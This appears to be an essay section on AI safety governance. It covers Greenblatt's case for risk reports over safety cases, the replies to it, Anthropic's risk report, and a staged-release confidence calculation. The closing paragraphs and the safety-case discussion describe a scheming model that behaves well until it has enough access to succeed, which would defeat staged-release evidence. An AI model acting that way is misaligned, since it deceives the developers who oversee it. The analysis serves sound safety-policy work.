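Ryan Greenblatt questions whether developers should argue for safety at all. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he proposes that companies publish a report with the evidence an outsider would need to estimate the risk, including incidents, broken commitments, interviews with staff and risks the company cannot rule out. The report would not have to state how large the risk is. Outside experts would review it, including anything the company removed before publication.

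Greenblatt expects that asking for safety cases would mostly produce bad ones. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, he argued that developers using known methods would struggle to find enough evidence to rule out scheming. He also thinks that asking researchers to argue for safety would distort their judgement, as Leveson had argued about engineers. The pressure on their judgement would be greater at an AI company that planned to continue whether or not it could make a good case.

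Greenblatt considers the obvious objection that this gives up the burden of proof. Evidence about AI risk is sparse, and companies can avoid looking for more. Requiring critics to prove danger, instead of requiring developers to prove safety, turns missing evidence from a reason to stop into a reason to continue. Greenblatt agrees that the burden should be on developers, but doubts that a poor safety case would make anyone act. He wants companies to admit when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety, and would allow them to include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise.

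Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already requires developers to collect evidence about risk from the start of development. They say Greenblatt's criticism applies to the paperwork that Haddon-Cave called "paper safety". But they are describing good practice, while Greenblatt is predicting what companies will do under pressure. A commenter on his post doubted that a new name would make companies more willing to write about extreme dangers. That objection is hard to dismiss, because a company that wants to look safe can leave things out whatever the document is called.

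When a company publishes its assessment may matter more than whether it calls it a safety case or a risk report. Another commenter on *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* pointed out that companies will probably write safety cases for new releases, but can publish risk reports at any time. Risk reports would therefore have an advantage if a company used its most capable model only internally.

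Anthropic has since adopted something like Greenblatt's format. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's first risk report, which is 104 pages long, notes that some risks were missing and suggests adding a section called "Risks Not Considered". Such a section could disclose known risks the company had chosen to leave out, but not risks nobody had thought of.

Anthropic's August report also concluded that the risk was low, which Greenblatt does not require, so risk reports and safety cases can overlap. A risk report without a conclusion leaves readers to estimate the probability themselves. That may be fairer when experts disagree, but a regulator who has to approve or reject a model still needs an estimate from someone.

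### Releasing a model in stages

Developers can introduce an AI model gradually, as airlines do with a new type of airliner, and for some harms they can do it quickly. Suppose reviewers start out 92% confident that a model is free of a dangerous fault whose effects the developer would notice at once. Under the confidence-horizon calculation for vehicle fleets, a period of use without incident then supports about five times that amount of further use.

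| Share of normal traffic | Queries a day | Days | Total queries by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million | 30 | 300 million |
| 10% | 100 million | 15 | 1.8 billion |
| 100% | 1 billion | 9 | 10.8 billion |

After 54 days without a failure, the record would support another 54 days at full traffic. The developer could finish all three stages before replacing the model. Jones and colleagues similarly suggest updating their forecasts during deployment. A company could track the highest elicitation probability among real queries and use it to predict how much longer it can safely continue. Using real queries would also make the forecast less dependent on old test queries.

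The calculation assumes that early users resemble later ones. If the company starts with trusted customers, it may learn nothing about criminals, who will arrive in the last stage. If it lets anyone join from the start, one person might do enormous damage in the first stage. A small fleet of cars limits the harm because each crash affects only a few people. But a model serving 1% of its normal traffic could still help one person start a pandemic that kills millions.

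Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how much harm a bad deployment decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether society could recover. By that test, staged release suits risks such as rude or inaccurate answers and many kinds of fraud. It also helps with dangerous requests if the company can spot failed attempts and fix the weakness before one succeeds. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, much as a regulator can ground a fleet of aircraft, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

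The method fits scheming worst, because a scheming model might behave well until it had enough access to succeed, whereas a car's chance of crashing doesn't depend on the size of the fleet. The model's good behaviour in the early stages would then give the developer unwarranted confidence. The first stage may also not be the safest, because companies often use a new model internally before releasing it. During that time it may write the company's code and work on its successors, with access that no customer would have.
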